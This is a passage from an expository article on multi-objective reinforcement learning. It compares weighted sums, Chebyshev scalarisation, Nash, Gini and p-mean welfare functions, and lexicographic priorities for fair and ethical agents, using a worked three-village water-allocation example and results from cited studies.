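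Qiu and colleagues prove the general result that, when policies may randomise, the set of average returns is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some set of strictly positive weights, including any that a rule such as generalised Gini welfare would choose from the same set of averages. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) also states that the Pareto front and the convex hull coincide when policies are randomised. An agent does not have to store infinitely many policies. Hayes and colleagues explain that a set containing a best policy for every choice of weights is enough, because mixing those policies can produce the rest of the front.

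However, a policy can be optimal for some weights and still not be the one those weights produce. With weights of one half each, (10, 0), (0, 10) and every mixture of the two score 5, so maximising the score does not favour the balanced mixture. Many standard algorithms consider only policies that never randomise, because at least one such policy is optimal, and so they return one of the extremes. Any change in the weights, however small, also breaks the tie in favour of an extreme. A designer who wants (5, 5) therefore has to mix the two policies deliberately or add a rule for breaking ties.

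Qiu and colleagues recommend Chebyshev scalarisation for this reason. Under this rule, the agent measures how far each policy falls short of the best achievable value of each component, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, the best value is 10 for each village. With equal weights and no randomising, the agent chooses (4, 4), because it falls short by 6 in both components, while each extreme falls short by 10 in one. If the agent may randomise, equal weights give (5, 5), and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give (6, 4). Qiu and colleagues prove that for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights that lead to it, with or without randomising, although some weights may also allow a policy that another one dominates.

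### How the rules compare in training

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested both rules in two small simulated worlds. Their learner, a version of Q-learning, estimates each action's future return separately for each objective, then combines them with one of the two rules. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1, trained the learner from scratch for each setting, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They compared it with Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it learns many non-dominated policies at once.

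The first world was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or travel further for a larger one. The objectives are the value of the treasure and the number of steps. Shah and Jeewa's version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a front that bends inwards, much like the example with (4, 4). They trained the weighted learners with 11 settings of the weights, for 400,000 steps each.

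| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and one of the most valuable, as expected from the geometry. Hypervolume, a standard measure of success, is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume while missing eight of the ten solutions, so a designer who relied on this measure would hardly notice that the compromises were missing.

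In theory, the Chebyshev rule can reach all ten solutions, so its result needs another explanation. Part of the problem is probably that the learner applies this non-linear rule to its estimates of future reward at each step, when it should apply it to the return of the whole episode. The proof by Qiu and colleagues concerns complete policies and does not guarantee that a step-by-step learner will find them.

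In the second world, Four-Room, an agent collects shapes of three kinds, and nobody knows the true Pareto front. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. Shah and Jeewa's table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, though their text gives 14 and 11. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. Both rules had 64 settings of the weights, so most settings either duplicated a solution or failed to find one. Some duplication is inevitable with a weighted sum, because each policy on the hull is best for a range of weights. B, for example, is best for every *k* between 13.2 and 20.25.

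Neither world involves sharing out a resource, and a front with a different shape could reverse the ranking of the two rules again. Shah and Jeewa also found that both weighted learners lost solutions they had discovered earlier in training. The shape of the front cannot explain this loss, and longer training did not seem to be the cause, because the number of solutions rose and fell throughout before it settled.

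## Which outcome does each welfare function favour?

A weighted sum gives village 3 the same priority whether it is the poorest village or the richest. To help whichever village is doing badly, the agent needs a rule whose priorities depend on the outcomes. Economists have developed many such welfare functions. They all assume that we can judge an allocation by knowing only how well off each recipient is under it, an assumption Endriss (2010) calls welfarist in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*.

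For *N* recipients with outcomes *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ, the main rules are:

- The sum, or utilitarian welfare, adds up the outcomes.
- Nash welfare is their geometric mean, (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × ... × *x*ₙ)^(1/*N*). It ranks outcomes in the same order as their product.
- Maximin ranks outcomes by their lowest component. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest component, then the third-lowest, and so on.
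- Generalised Gini welfare sorts the components from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest component and the smallest on the highest.
- The *p*-mean is ((*x*₁^*p* + ... + *x*ₙ^*p*)/*N*)^(1/*p*), where *p* is at most 1. It equals the ordinary mean at *p* = 1 and approaches Nash welfare as *p* approaches 0 and maximin as *p* approaches minus infinity.

Applied to the three villages, these rules can favour any of the three policies:

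| Rule | A (10, 9, 1) | B (8, 6, 4) | C (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **20** | 18 | 15 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 90 | **192** | 125 |
| Lowest outcome (maximin) | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| Gini, weights 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | **6.07** | 5.74 | 5.00 |
| Gini, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 5.17 | **5.33** | 5.00 |
| Gini, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.50 | 4.80 | **5.00** |

Total benefit multiplied by equity also belongs to the Gini family. Dividing it by 3 gives the Gini rule with weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The rescaled version from the tax simulation has weights 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is why it left out the best-off village.

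The *p*-mean moves through the same three choices as *p* falls:

| *p* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6.67** | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | **6.22** | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 5.70 | **5.89** | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.48 | **5.77** | 5.00 |
| −3 | 1.44 | **5.13** | 5.00 |
| −4 | 1.32 | 4.97 | **5.00** |
| −∞ | 1.00 | 4.00 | **5.00** |

The favoured outcome changes at about *p* = 0.6 and *p* = −3.8. Many researchers call this family of welfare functions α-fairness and use the parameter α = 1 − *p*, as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does. Nash welfare is then at α = 1, and maximin is the limit as α goes to infinity.

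A small extra benefit to a village with *x* units raises the *p*-mean in proportion to *x*^(*p*−1). The next unit therefore counts 2^(1−*p*) times as much for one village as for another that has twice as much. This ratio is 1 at *p* = 1, 2 at *p* = 0 and 32 at *p* = −4. C is a more extreme choice than it looks in the first table, because anyone who uses a *p*-mean to choose C over B must accept that a small gain to one village can outweigh a loss almost 28 times as large to a village with twice as much.

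### The moral views behind the rules

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, traces the sum to the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who measured a society's well-being by the total or average. Maximin comes from John Rawls and measures a society's well-being by the position of its worst-off members. Prioritarians, who hold the priority view described earlier, are in between.

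A *p*-mean with *p* below 1 fits the priority view closely, because the value of a benefit depends only on how much its recipient already has. Under a Gini rule, it depends on the recipient's rank relative to others. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from worst-off to best-off, and the agent can give villages 1 and 2 either (10, 2) or (5, 5). If village 3 has 1 unit, the rule favours (5, 5), by 3.00 to 2.83. If village 3 has 12 units, it favours (10, 2), by 6.33 to 6.17, although nothing has changed for villages 1 and 2. A prioritarian has no reason to let village 3 affect this choice, but an egalitarian who objects to inequality as such might, since inequality is a relation between all three villages.

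The formula alone does not show which view its user holds. The *p*-mean at *p* = 0.5 ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the square roots of the villages' water shares, the utilitarian's rule in the earlier example about gambles. A utilitarian could use it because they think water is worth less to those who have plenty, and a prioritarian could use it because they think the poor have a stronger claim.

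Rawls imagines us choosing a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in it will be ours. Cousins recasts this as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then chooses which of its inhabitants the designer will become. Against a hostile opponent, the best strategy is to make the worst position as good as possible, so the designer picks C. Robert Nozick objected that this strategy is too risk-averse, and Harsanyi thought Rawls's principle unsuitable as a basis for morality. Cousins responds by weakening the opponent. If the opponent must assign the designer to the three villages with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but may choose which village gets which probability, the designer maximises the Gini rule with those weights and picks B. If the three probabilities must be equal, the designer maximises the sum and picks A.

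In the game, the utilitarian and the Rawlsian differ only in how pessimistic they are. I think their moral disagreement involves more than pessimism, since a person can believe that the poor have a stronger claim without being afraid of becoming poor.

 Cousins also points out that the Gini family follows from axioms about fairness that have nothing to do with risk.

### The axioms that separate them

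An axiom is a condition that a ranking of outcomes should arguably satisfy. One axiom, monotonicity, requires the score to rise whenever one recipient gains and nobody loses. Maximin satisfies only a weak version, because moving from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 5, 5) leaves its score unchanged. Leximin ranks (9, 5, 5) higher because it compares the other components when the lowest ones are equal.

Symmetry requires that swapping two recipients' outcomes make no difference. All the rules above satisfy it, but the choice of recipients can matter more than the choice of rule. In the earlier example with 1,000, 900 and 100 inhabitants, policy A gives every inhabitant an equal share and also has the largest total. If we apply the rules to inhabitants instead of villages, all of them favour A, including maximin.

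Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, an outcome should improve when a better-off recipient gives some benefit to a worse-off one, provided the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. A welfare function that simply sums the benefits rates the outcomes before and after such a transfer equally. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that every *p*-mean with *p* below 1 satisfies the principle.

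Leximin satisfies a much more demanding condition, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) calls strong equity. Under this condition, a change is an improvement whenever the worse off of two people gains, the better off loses and their order stays the same, even if the total falls. Moving from (10, 9, 1) to (2, 9, 1.1) is therefore an improvement, though village 1 loses 8 units and village 3 gains only 0.1. The same move lowers Nash welfare, because the product falls from 90 to 19.8.

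*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists another condition, independence of unconcerned agents, which says that recipients whose outcomes stay the same should not affect the comparison. The Gini rule broke this condition when village 3's position changed the choice between (10, 2) and (5, 5). A continuous rule that satisfies it, along with monotonicity and symmetry, must rank outcomes by the sum of some function of each component. If multiplying every component by the same number must also leave the ranking unchanged, that function has to be a power or a logarithm. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) also requires the score itself to double when every outcome doubles and to equal 1 when everybody has 1, which leaves only the *p*-means.

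Rescaling every component by the same factor doesn't change which outcome any of the rules above favours. Only Nash welfare is also unaffected by rescaling a single component. Suppose an engineer records village 3's benefit in units a tenth the size, so that outcomes A, B and C become (10, 9, 10), (8, 6, 40) and (5, 5, 50). Every product is ten times as large, so Nash welfare still favours B. The sums are now 29, 54 and 60, so the sum rule switches from A to C. The lowest components are 9, 6 and 5, so maximin switches from C to A.

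Nash welfare depends on where we set zero. If village 3 has the well described earlier and we count its 8 units, the outcomes are (10, 9, 9), (8, 6, 12) and (5, 5, 13). The products are 810, 576 and 325, so Nash welfare now favours A. The ranking by sum stays the same, because the well adds 8 to every policy's total.

| Rule | Rises if one gains and none lose | Rises with Pigou-Dalton transfers | Ignores unaffected recipients | Ignores the scale of one component |
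|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nash welfare (positive outcomes) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | not always | not always | no | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gini, positive decreasing weights | yes | yes | no | no |

### What each rule can cost

The three rules can lead to very different divisions when the canal leaks. Suppose the operator can freely divide 18 units of water, and two thirds of what goes to village 3 leaks away. The sum is highest when village 3 gets nothing, for example with benefits of (9, 9, 0). Nash welfare is highest when each village is sent 6 units, however badly the canal leaks, and the benefits here are (6, 6, 2). The smallest benefit, which maximin maximises, is highest when village 3 is sent three times as much water as each of the others, for benefits of (3.6, 3.6, 3.6). The total benefits are 18, 14 and 10.8 respectively.

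The standard objection to the sum is that it can neglect a minority. In Endriss's example, it ranks an allocation worth 101 to one person and 0 to another above one worth 50 to each. The problem grows with the number of people who gain. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful shocks. Nobody can free the worker without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the worker however many people are watching, but under the sum, the enjoyment of enough viewers would outweigh the worker's pain.

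Nash welfare and the other *p*-means with finite *p* reduce this problem but do not remove it. Raising one person from 1 unit to 10 multiplies the product by 10. If this makes 230 other people each drop from 100 units to 99, the product falls overall, so Nash welfare opposes the change. If only 229 people drop, Nash welfare favours the change.

Maximin protects the one person in every such case, but at any cost to the others. It ranks (2, 2, 2) above (100, 100, 1.9). Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, describes the two dangers as the tyrannies of aggregation and non-aggregation, and proves that it is hard to avoid both. Suppose we accept two modest-sounding principles:

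- A gain of 5 units to a poor person justifies a loss of 0.1 to each rich person, however many there are.
- A gain of 2 units to each of 100 people justifies a loss of 1 unit to any one person.

In a population of 30 poor people and 18,000 rich ones, we first help each poor person in turn. By the end, each poor person has gained 5 units and each rich person has lost 3. We then take 1 unit from each poor person six times. Each time we take a unit, we give 2 units to each member of a different group of 100 rich people, so these 180 steps reach all 18,000. Every step is acceptable under the principles, yet everyone ends up 1 unit worse off than at the start.

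Sakamoto avoids this problem by replacing the fixed number of gainers with a fixed share of the population, but then a judgement may change if we duplicate the whole population, with every outcome copied exactly. Suppose we insist that duplication must not matter, and that for any gain to a worse-off person there is some loss small enough for any number of better-off people to bear. Then, given symmetry and monotonicity, the ranking has to be leximin. So if we never let many small losses outweigh a worse-off person's gain, we end up with a rule that also imposes large losses on better-off people. I find the fixed share easier to accept than that, but it makes the protection one villager gets depend on how many neighbours there are.

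Nash welfare has a different weakness. If one village is bound to get nothing, the product is 0 whatever the others get, so (0, 100, 100) and (0, 1, 1) tie. It is also undefined for negative outcomes. Fan and colleagues therefore consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are not negative, and they maximise the sum of ln(*x*ᵢ + λ), where λ is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm finite. The size of λ is a moral choice, because it affects how easily gains to some villages can make up for another getting nothing. With λ = 1, (100, 100, 0) easily beats (2, 2, 1), but (2, 2, 1) wins when λ = 0.0001.

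### Learning with Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues tested Nash welfare on a resource-gathering task. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and collects gold, gems and swords, which appear at random places and sometimes vanish. Each type of item has its own component of the reward, and each item collected adds 10 points to that component. Their learner, Welfare Q-learning, estimates a vector of future rewards for each action. It adds the rewards collected so far to each estimate and takes the action whose total gives the highest welfare. This method is approximate because finding the exact optimum is intractable in general.

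For comparison, an agent was trained on a weighted sum, with weights chosen by searching for the highest Nash welfare. Over 50 runs, it collected a reasonable total but largely ignored one type of resource, and Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare of all the methods.

When all three resources were worth the same, the weighted-sum agent neglected swords and the Nash agent collected a balanced mixture. The researchers then raised the value of swords fivefold, to 50, as an engineer might do to correct the neglect. The weighted-sum agent switched to swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected much the same mixture as before, as the theory predicts, because the change multiplies every policy's product by five.

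In a second task, the agent drove a taxi that served several routes but could carry only one passenger at a time. No set of weights produced deliveries on every route. Switching between policies that each specialised in one route did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning, once the researchers had tuned the switching interval to 227 steps. Switching worked less well in the resource task, because an agent looking for gold walks past nearby gems.

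An agent can balance the components with little loss in the total. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 300 recorded random walks through four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different component. The agent that maximised the sum favoured the nearest goal and earned a total of 0.086, while the one that maximised Nash welfare earned 0.082, about 5% less. The Jain index, a measure of equality that reaches 1 when all components are equal, was 0.500 for the first agent and 0.996 for the second. For the villages, moving from A to B lowers the total by 10%, and moving to C lowers it by 25%. The size of the loss depends on the available policies, so a small loss in one simulation is little evidence of a small loss in another.

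The same researchers explain why fixed weights cannot simply replace Nash welfare. At the Nash optimum, each component has an implicit weight equal to one divided by its outcome. For policy B these weights are 1/8, 1/6 and 1/4. If a designer fixes them in advance, A and B both score 3, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum may well choose A.

### A few policies for every *p*

A designer who decides to use the *p*-means has to choose *p*. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving decision-makers a portfolio, a short list of policies that covers every value of *p* up to 1. An approximation ratio measures the portfolio's quality. A ratio of 0.9 means that, for every such *p*, at least one policy on the list achieves 90% or more of the highest *p*-mean available.

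In the village example, B alone has a ratio of 0.8 because it scores 4 against C's 5 under maximin, its worst case. B and C together have a ratio of 0.9 because B scores 18 against A's 20 under the sum. All three together have a ratio of 1.

The algorithm starts at a *p* so low that the best policy for it is also good enough for every lower *p*. It then searches for a higher *p* up to which the current policy remains good enough, adds the best policy for that *p*, and repeats these steps until it reaches *p* = 1. The researchers prove that the number of policies grows at most with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards. This limit does not depend on the number of people affected.

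They tested the method on three problems:

- **Disaster aid.** An agency divides aid among 12 simulated clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. It has up to 150 units to give in each of four rounds, while initial needs add up to 5,450. A cluster whose need goes partly unmet has a 30% chance of needing more in the next round. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate policies from priorities such as lowest income or greatest need.
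- **Health calls.** ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends mothers automated weekly voice messages about health, and its health workers can telephone only some of them. The researchers used data on 2,100 beneficiaries to simulate 12 weeks of calls. They had 200 candidate policies, each trained on a reward that favoured different social groups.
- **Taxi.** This is a version of Fan and colleagues' task with four routes.

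The researchers applied the *p*-mean to each episode in the taxi experiment and to average outcomes in the other two. The table gives the approximation ratio for each portfolio size where they report one.

| Policies | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | – |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
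| 6 | – | 0.999 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

Two policies were enough for a ratio above 0.9 in the disaster aid and health call problems, and three were enough in the taxi task. Choosing values of *p* at random worked less well. With random values, five policies reached 0.889 for disaster aid, seven reached 0.953 for health calls, and ten reached only 0.65 for the taxi. The taxi ratios rise and fall because the learner does not always find the best policy for a given *p*.

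The method takes a lot of computation because it has to find the best policy for many values of *p* that don't end up on the list. It needed 62 such searches to build the five-policy portfolio for disaster aid and 144 to build the ten-policy portfolio for the taxi. A faster version runs a fixed number of searches where the current list seems weakest. It reached 0.921 for disaster aid with five searches and 0.92 for the taxi with ten. For health calls, it reached 0.990 with seven searches, compared with 1.000 for the original method with 69.

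Even a portfolio with a ratio of 1.000 would not be much good if none of the 10,000 aid policies was, because the ratio compares it only with those candidates. High ratios can also hide large differences in who gets what. At *p* = 0.6, A and B have almost the same score, so either could replace the other in a portfolio, yet village 3 gets 1 unit under A and 4 under B. The researchers' charts of how each policy affects different groups are therefore at least as useful to a decision-maker as the ratios. One portfolio for the health programme contained three policies with visibly different effects on age and education groups.

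### Learning a set of Gini-fair policies

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) do something similar for generalised Gini welfare. They train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can supply new weights later without retraining it.

The paper's main theorem states that at least one of the policies that are best for some weighted sum also maximises Gini welfare. This holds only if the agent may mix policies. In the earlier example with outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weighted sum selects (4, 4), but the Gini rule with weights 0.7 and 0.3 does, because (4, 4) scores 4 and the other two score 3. The proof finds a best policy for each ordering of the weights separately. Here those policies give (10, 0) and (0, 10), and neither maximises Gini welfare, which always uses the less favourable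 ordering. If the agent may toss a coin between them, the average outcome is (5, 5), which scores 5, and the theorem holds for average outcomes.

A policy that takes past rewards into account can do at least as well as one that ignores them, and a policy that randomises can do at least as well as one that does not. Suppose the agent has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5), with a weight of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher. Judged on the new rewards alone, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. Judged on the totals, (10, 10) scores 10 and (15, 5) scores 7, so (0, 10) is the better choice. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise adds accumulated rewards to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward.

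Siddique and colleagues built three learners: a basic one, one that remembers accumulated rewards, and one that remembers them and also randomises. They compared these learners with three existing methods for learning sets of policies, using three simulations and five random seeds. In the first simulation, a conservation agency manages sea otters and the northern abalone, an endangered shellfish that the otters eat. In the second, an agent gathers resources on a grid, where gold and gems are worth 1 and stones are worth 0.4. In the third, an online shop chooses which of seven products to advertise.

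The new learners achieved the highest Gini welfare in all three tasks. This was partly expected, because the existing methods did not aim at Gini welfare. Memory helped in the conservation task, and randomising helped further. The learner with both also had the largest hypervolume, the coverage measure described earlier, in every task. The margin was clear in resource gathering, at 24.4 against 17.5 for the best existing method, but in advertising it was far smaller than the variation between runs.

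The resource task also produced an example of levelling down. Two of the existing methods had little variation between gold, gems and stones because they collected little of anything. The learner with memory and randomising had more variation, but it also collected more resources and had the highest Gini welfare. Measuring fairness by variation alone would have wrongly ranked the two existing methods above it.

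The meaning of the user's weights is less clear. Siddique and colleagues tested the conservation policies with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and their learners kept the two species more balanced than an existing method did. But a Gini rule attaches its weights to ranks rather than species. After sorting, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are the same, so a user can choose how much priority the scarcer species gets but can't favour otters over abalone.

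### Do rules for people suit values?

Symmetry between people is meant to discard this information. The case for symmetry between otters and abalone is weaker. Siddique and colleagues treat equal population densities as fair, but a healthy coast might support very different densities of predator and prey. Gold, gems and stones have no claim to equal treatment. A designer might want some of each, but only because a collection that lacks one is less useful.

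Kim, Moondra and colleagues say that the components of their reward vector could be stakeholders or "abstract differences in values or preferences". The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the reasons for the axioms differ. Total benefit and equality have no common unit, so a Pigou-Dalton transfer between them makes no sense. Maximin again depends on how the designer writes the equality score, favouring C if the score is a fraction and A if it is a percentage. The moral argument for priority does not apply to values either, because it concerns people who are badly off, such as those in a village with 1 unit of water, and a low equality score does not by itself make anyone badly off.

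A designer may still have good reasons to avoid sacrificing one value completely for another. The first improvements in equality may matter more than the last, for instance. This supports a rule with diminishing returns, but not one that treats the values alike. Cousins describes weighted *p*-means, which keep the diminishing returns and drop the symmetry. In the weighted version of Nash welfare, each component has an exponent that expresses its importance:

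| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| total² × equity | **280** | 276 | 225 |
| total × equity | 14.0 | **15.3** | 15.0 |
| total × equity² | 9.8 | 13.1 | **15.0** |

Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, these exponents do not depend on the units. An exponent of 2 on equity means that a 1% rise in equity is worth about as much as a 2% rise in total benefit, whether equity is written as a fraction or a percentage. But the exponents' effect does depend on where zero is set. If the designer treats an equity of 0.5 as the worst tolerable level and measures equity from there, the plain product becomes 4.0 for A, 6.3 for B and 7.5 for C, and the choice moves from B to C with the exponents unchanged.

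## When should one value never be traded for another?

Most of the rules so far let a large enough gain in one component make up for a small loss in another. Many people think some of these exchanges are wrong no matter how large the gain. They would not leave a village without drinking water to improve the harvest elsewhere. A designer can build this view into an agent by ranking the values strictly, setting a minimum for a value, or limiting some expected harm.

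### Priorities, minimums and limits

Under lexicographic priority, a lower-ranked value is used only to break ties on the higher-ranked ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this by elimination. Π₀ is the set of all policies, Π₁ contains the policies in Π₀ with the highest expected return on the first objective, Π₂ contains the policies in Π₁ with the highest expected return on the second, and so on. In the village example, only policy A survives the first round if total benefit comes first, and only C survives if equity comes first, so the lower-ranked value doesn't affect the choice in either case.

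To secure a minimum and then maximise the rest, the designer adds thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, set a threshold τᵢ for every objective except the last and replace each value *v*ᵢ with min(*v*ᵢ, τᵢ), so that anything above the threshold counts as equal to it. They then compare policies in order of priority as before. Suppose the components are the three villages' benefits, each with a threshold of 4 units, followed by the total:

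| Policy | Village 1, up to 4 | Village 2, up to 4 | Village 3, up to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | **18** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

A drops out because of village 3, and B beats C on the total.

Some researchers instead use a slack, which limits how far an objective may fall below its best achievable level. As Tercan and Prabhu explain, a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes, while one with a slack accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. If total benefit comes first with a slack of 10%, A and B both qualify, and the agent chooses B because it is more equitable. With a slack of 25%, C also qualifies, and the agent chooses it because it is the most equitable of the three.

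A constraint has a similar effect without ranking anything. The agent maximises its expected reward *V* on condition that an expected cost *C* stays at or below a limit *d*. During training it maximises

*V* − λ(*C* − *d*),

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is an adjustable penalty. After each round of learning, λ changes to max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*)), where η is a small step size. The penalty therefore grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks, but never below zero, when there is room to spare.

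The designer chooses a minimum benefit of 4 units for village 3, and training finds a weight that meets it. Let *V* be the total benefit, *C* be 4 minus village 3's benefit, and *d* be 0. The scores are then 20 − 3λ for A, 18 for B and 15 + λ for C. With no penalty the agent runs A and exceeds the limit by 3 units, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2/3, the agent switches to B, which meets the limit exactly, and λ stops rising. B stays best until λ reaches 3. Because the total already counts village 3 once, the range of λ from 2/3 to 3 corresponds to the weights between 5/3 and 4 that selected B under a weighted sum.

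Skalse and colleagues use the same device to enforce strict priorities. They maximise the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the best level found for it. They point out that an ordinary constraint, by contrast, requires the designer to know what level is attainable. An ordinary constraint also stops mattering once the agent meets it, whereas a strict priority on safety makes the agent as safe as it can be.

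### How an agent learns to respect a ranking

One algorithm from Skalse and colleagues estimates future reward separately for each objective. At every step it discards the actions whose estimate on the first objective is more than a tolerance τ below the best. It then applies the same rule to the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm learns a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. Designers generally cannot know that difference in advance.

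With a larger tolerance τ, the long-run loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per step could reduce the return on that objective by a whole unit, so concessions that look negligible at each gate opening can add up over the year.

Thresholds make learning harder. Ordinary Q-learning works because the value of an action now depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the best next action. Tercan and Prabhu show that this relation fails under thresholded priorities, so Q-learning loses its usual guarantee. They found that existing versions fail on a common kind of task, in which reaching a goal is the top priority and the lower objectives concern the route. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid worsening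 the objectives above it.

A designer could instead map the whole Pareto front and pick the best policy under the ranking. But *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that this requires a dense and accurate map, which becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. Researchers therefore still build rankings into the agent itself. One agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises the expected number of norm violations and considers its task reward last.

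### Finding a weight that is large enough

A strict ranking seems to rule out a weighted sum, because any finite weight puts a price on the first value. However, when an agent has a finite number of policies to choose from, the price only has to be higher than anything on offer. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact in a method they call ethical embedding. The agent has a goal of its own, with reward *R*₀, and the two-part ethical reward described earlier, *R*ₑ. They want the agent to achieve the highest possible ethical return and, among the policies that do, to pursue its own goal as well as possible. The algorithm finds the smallest weight *w* for which an agent that maximises *R*₀ + *wR*ₑ will do this:

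1. Compute the part of the convex hull that positive values of *w* can select.
2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest ethical return and the one with the second-highest.
3. Find the weight at which their scores are equal. Any larger weight will do.

The third step compares only the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical returns. As *w* rises, each new best policy has a higher ethical return than the one before, so the second-highest is the last to be replaced. If equity is the ethical objective and total benefit is the agent's own goal, the two policies are C and B, and the weight must exceed 20.25, the value above which C was better than B earlier.

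The test environment is the Public Civility Game, the small grid world with garbage in the agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. Putting the garbage in a bin earns an ethical reward of 10, and throwing it at the other agent costs 10. The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Return on own goal | Ethical return | Best when *w* is |
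|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the norm | 4.67 | −5.0 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The researchers set *w* to 0.71 and trained an ordinary Q-learning agent for 5,000 episodes. It settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500.

In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduced the ethical rewards to 1 and −1, which raised the required weight from 0.7 to 7. The article's description of training still gives a weight of 0.71, probably left over from the earlier version. In the article's own table, that weight leads to the unethical policy, so the guarantee depends completely on the scale of the rewards.

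A sufficient weight provably exists for every finite environment in which ethical behaviour, as they define it, is possible. An unethical policy may do better on the agent's own goal, but it also falls short ethically, and a large enough weight on that shortfall cancels the advantage. Only finitely many policies never randomise, so one of them requires the largest weight, and any weight above that is enough for all. The argument does not carry over to an agent that can open a gate to any height, because the shortfalls may then be arbitrarily small.

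Choosing the smallest weight also leaves little room for error. At 0.71, the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily settle on the wrong one. A higher weight would be safer and would leave the best policy unchanged. The method also needs a model of the environment to compute the hull, so the designer has already found the ethical policy before the agent starts learning. The guarantee covers only what the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still throw garbage at people while it learns.

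### Ranking several moral values

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any number of values in a fixed order. It treats the agent's own goal as a value called achievement, which can take any place except first. The ethical policy is the lexicographically best one, that is, the one that does best on the first value, with ties broken by the second value, and so on. Such a policy always exists in a finite environment, so the method no longer has to assume that the agent can satisfy every norm.

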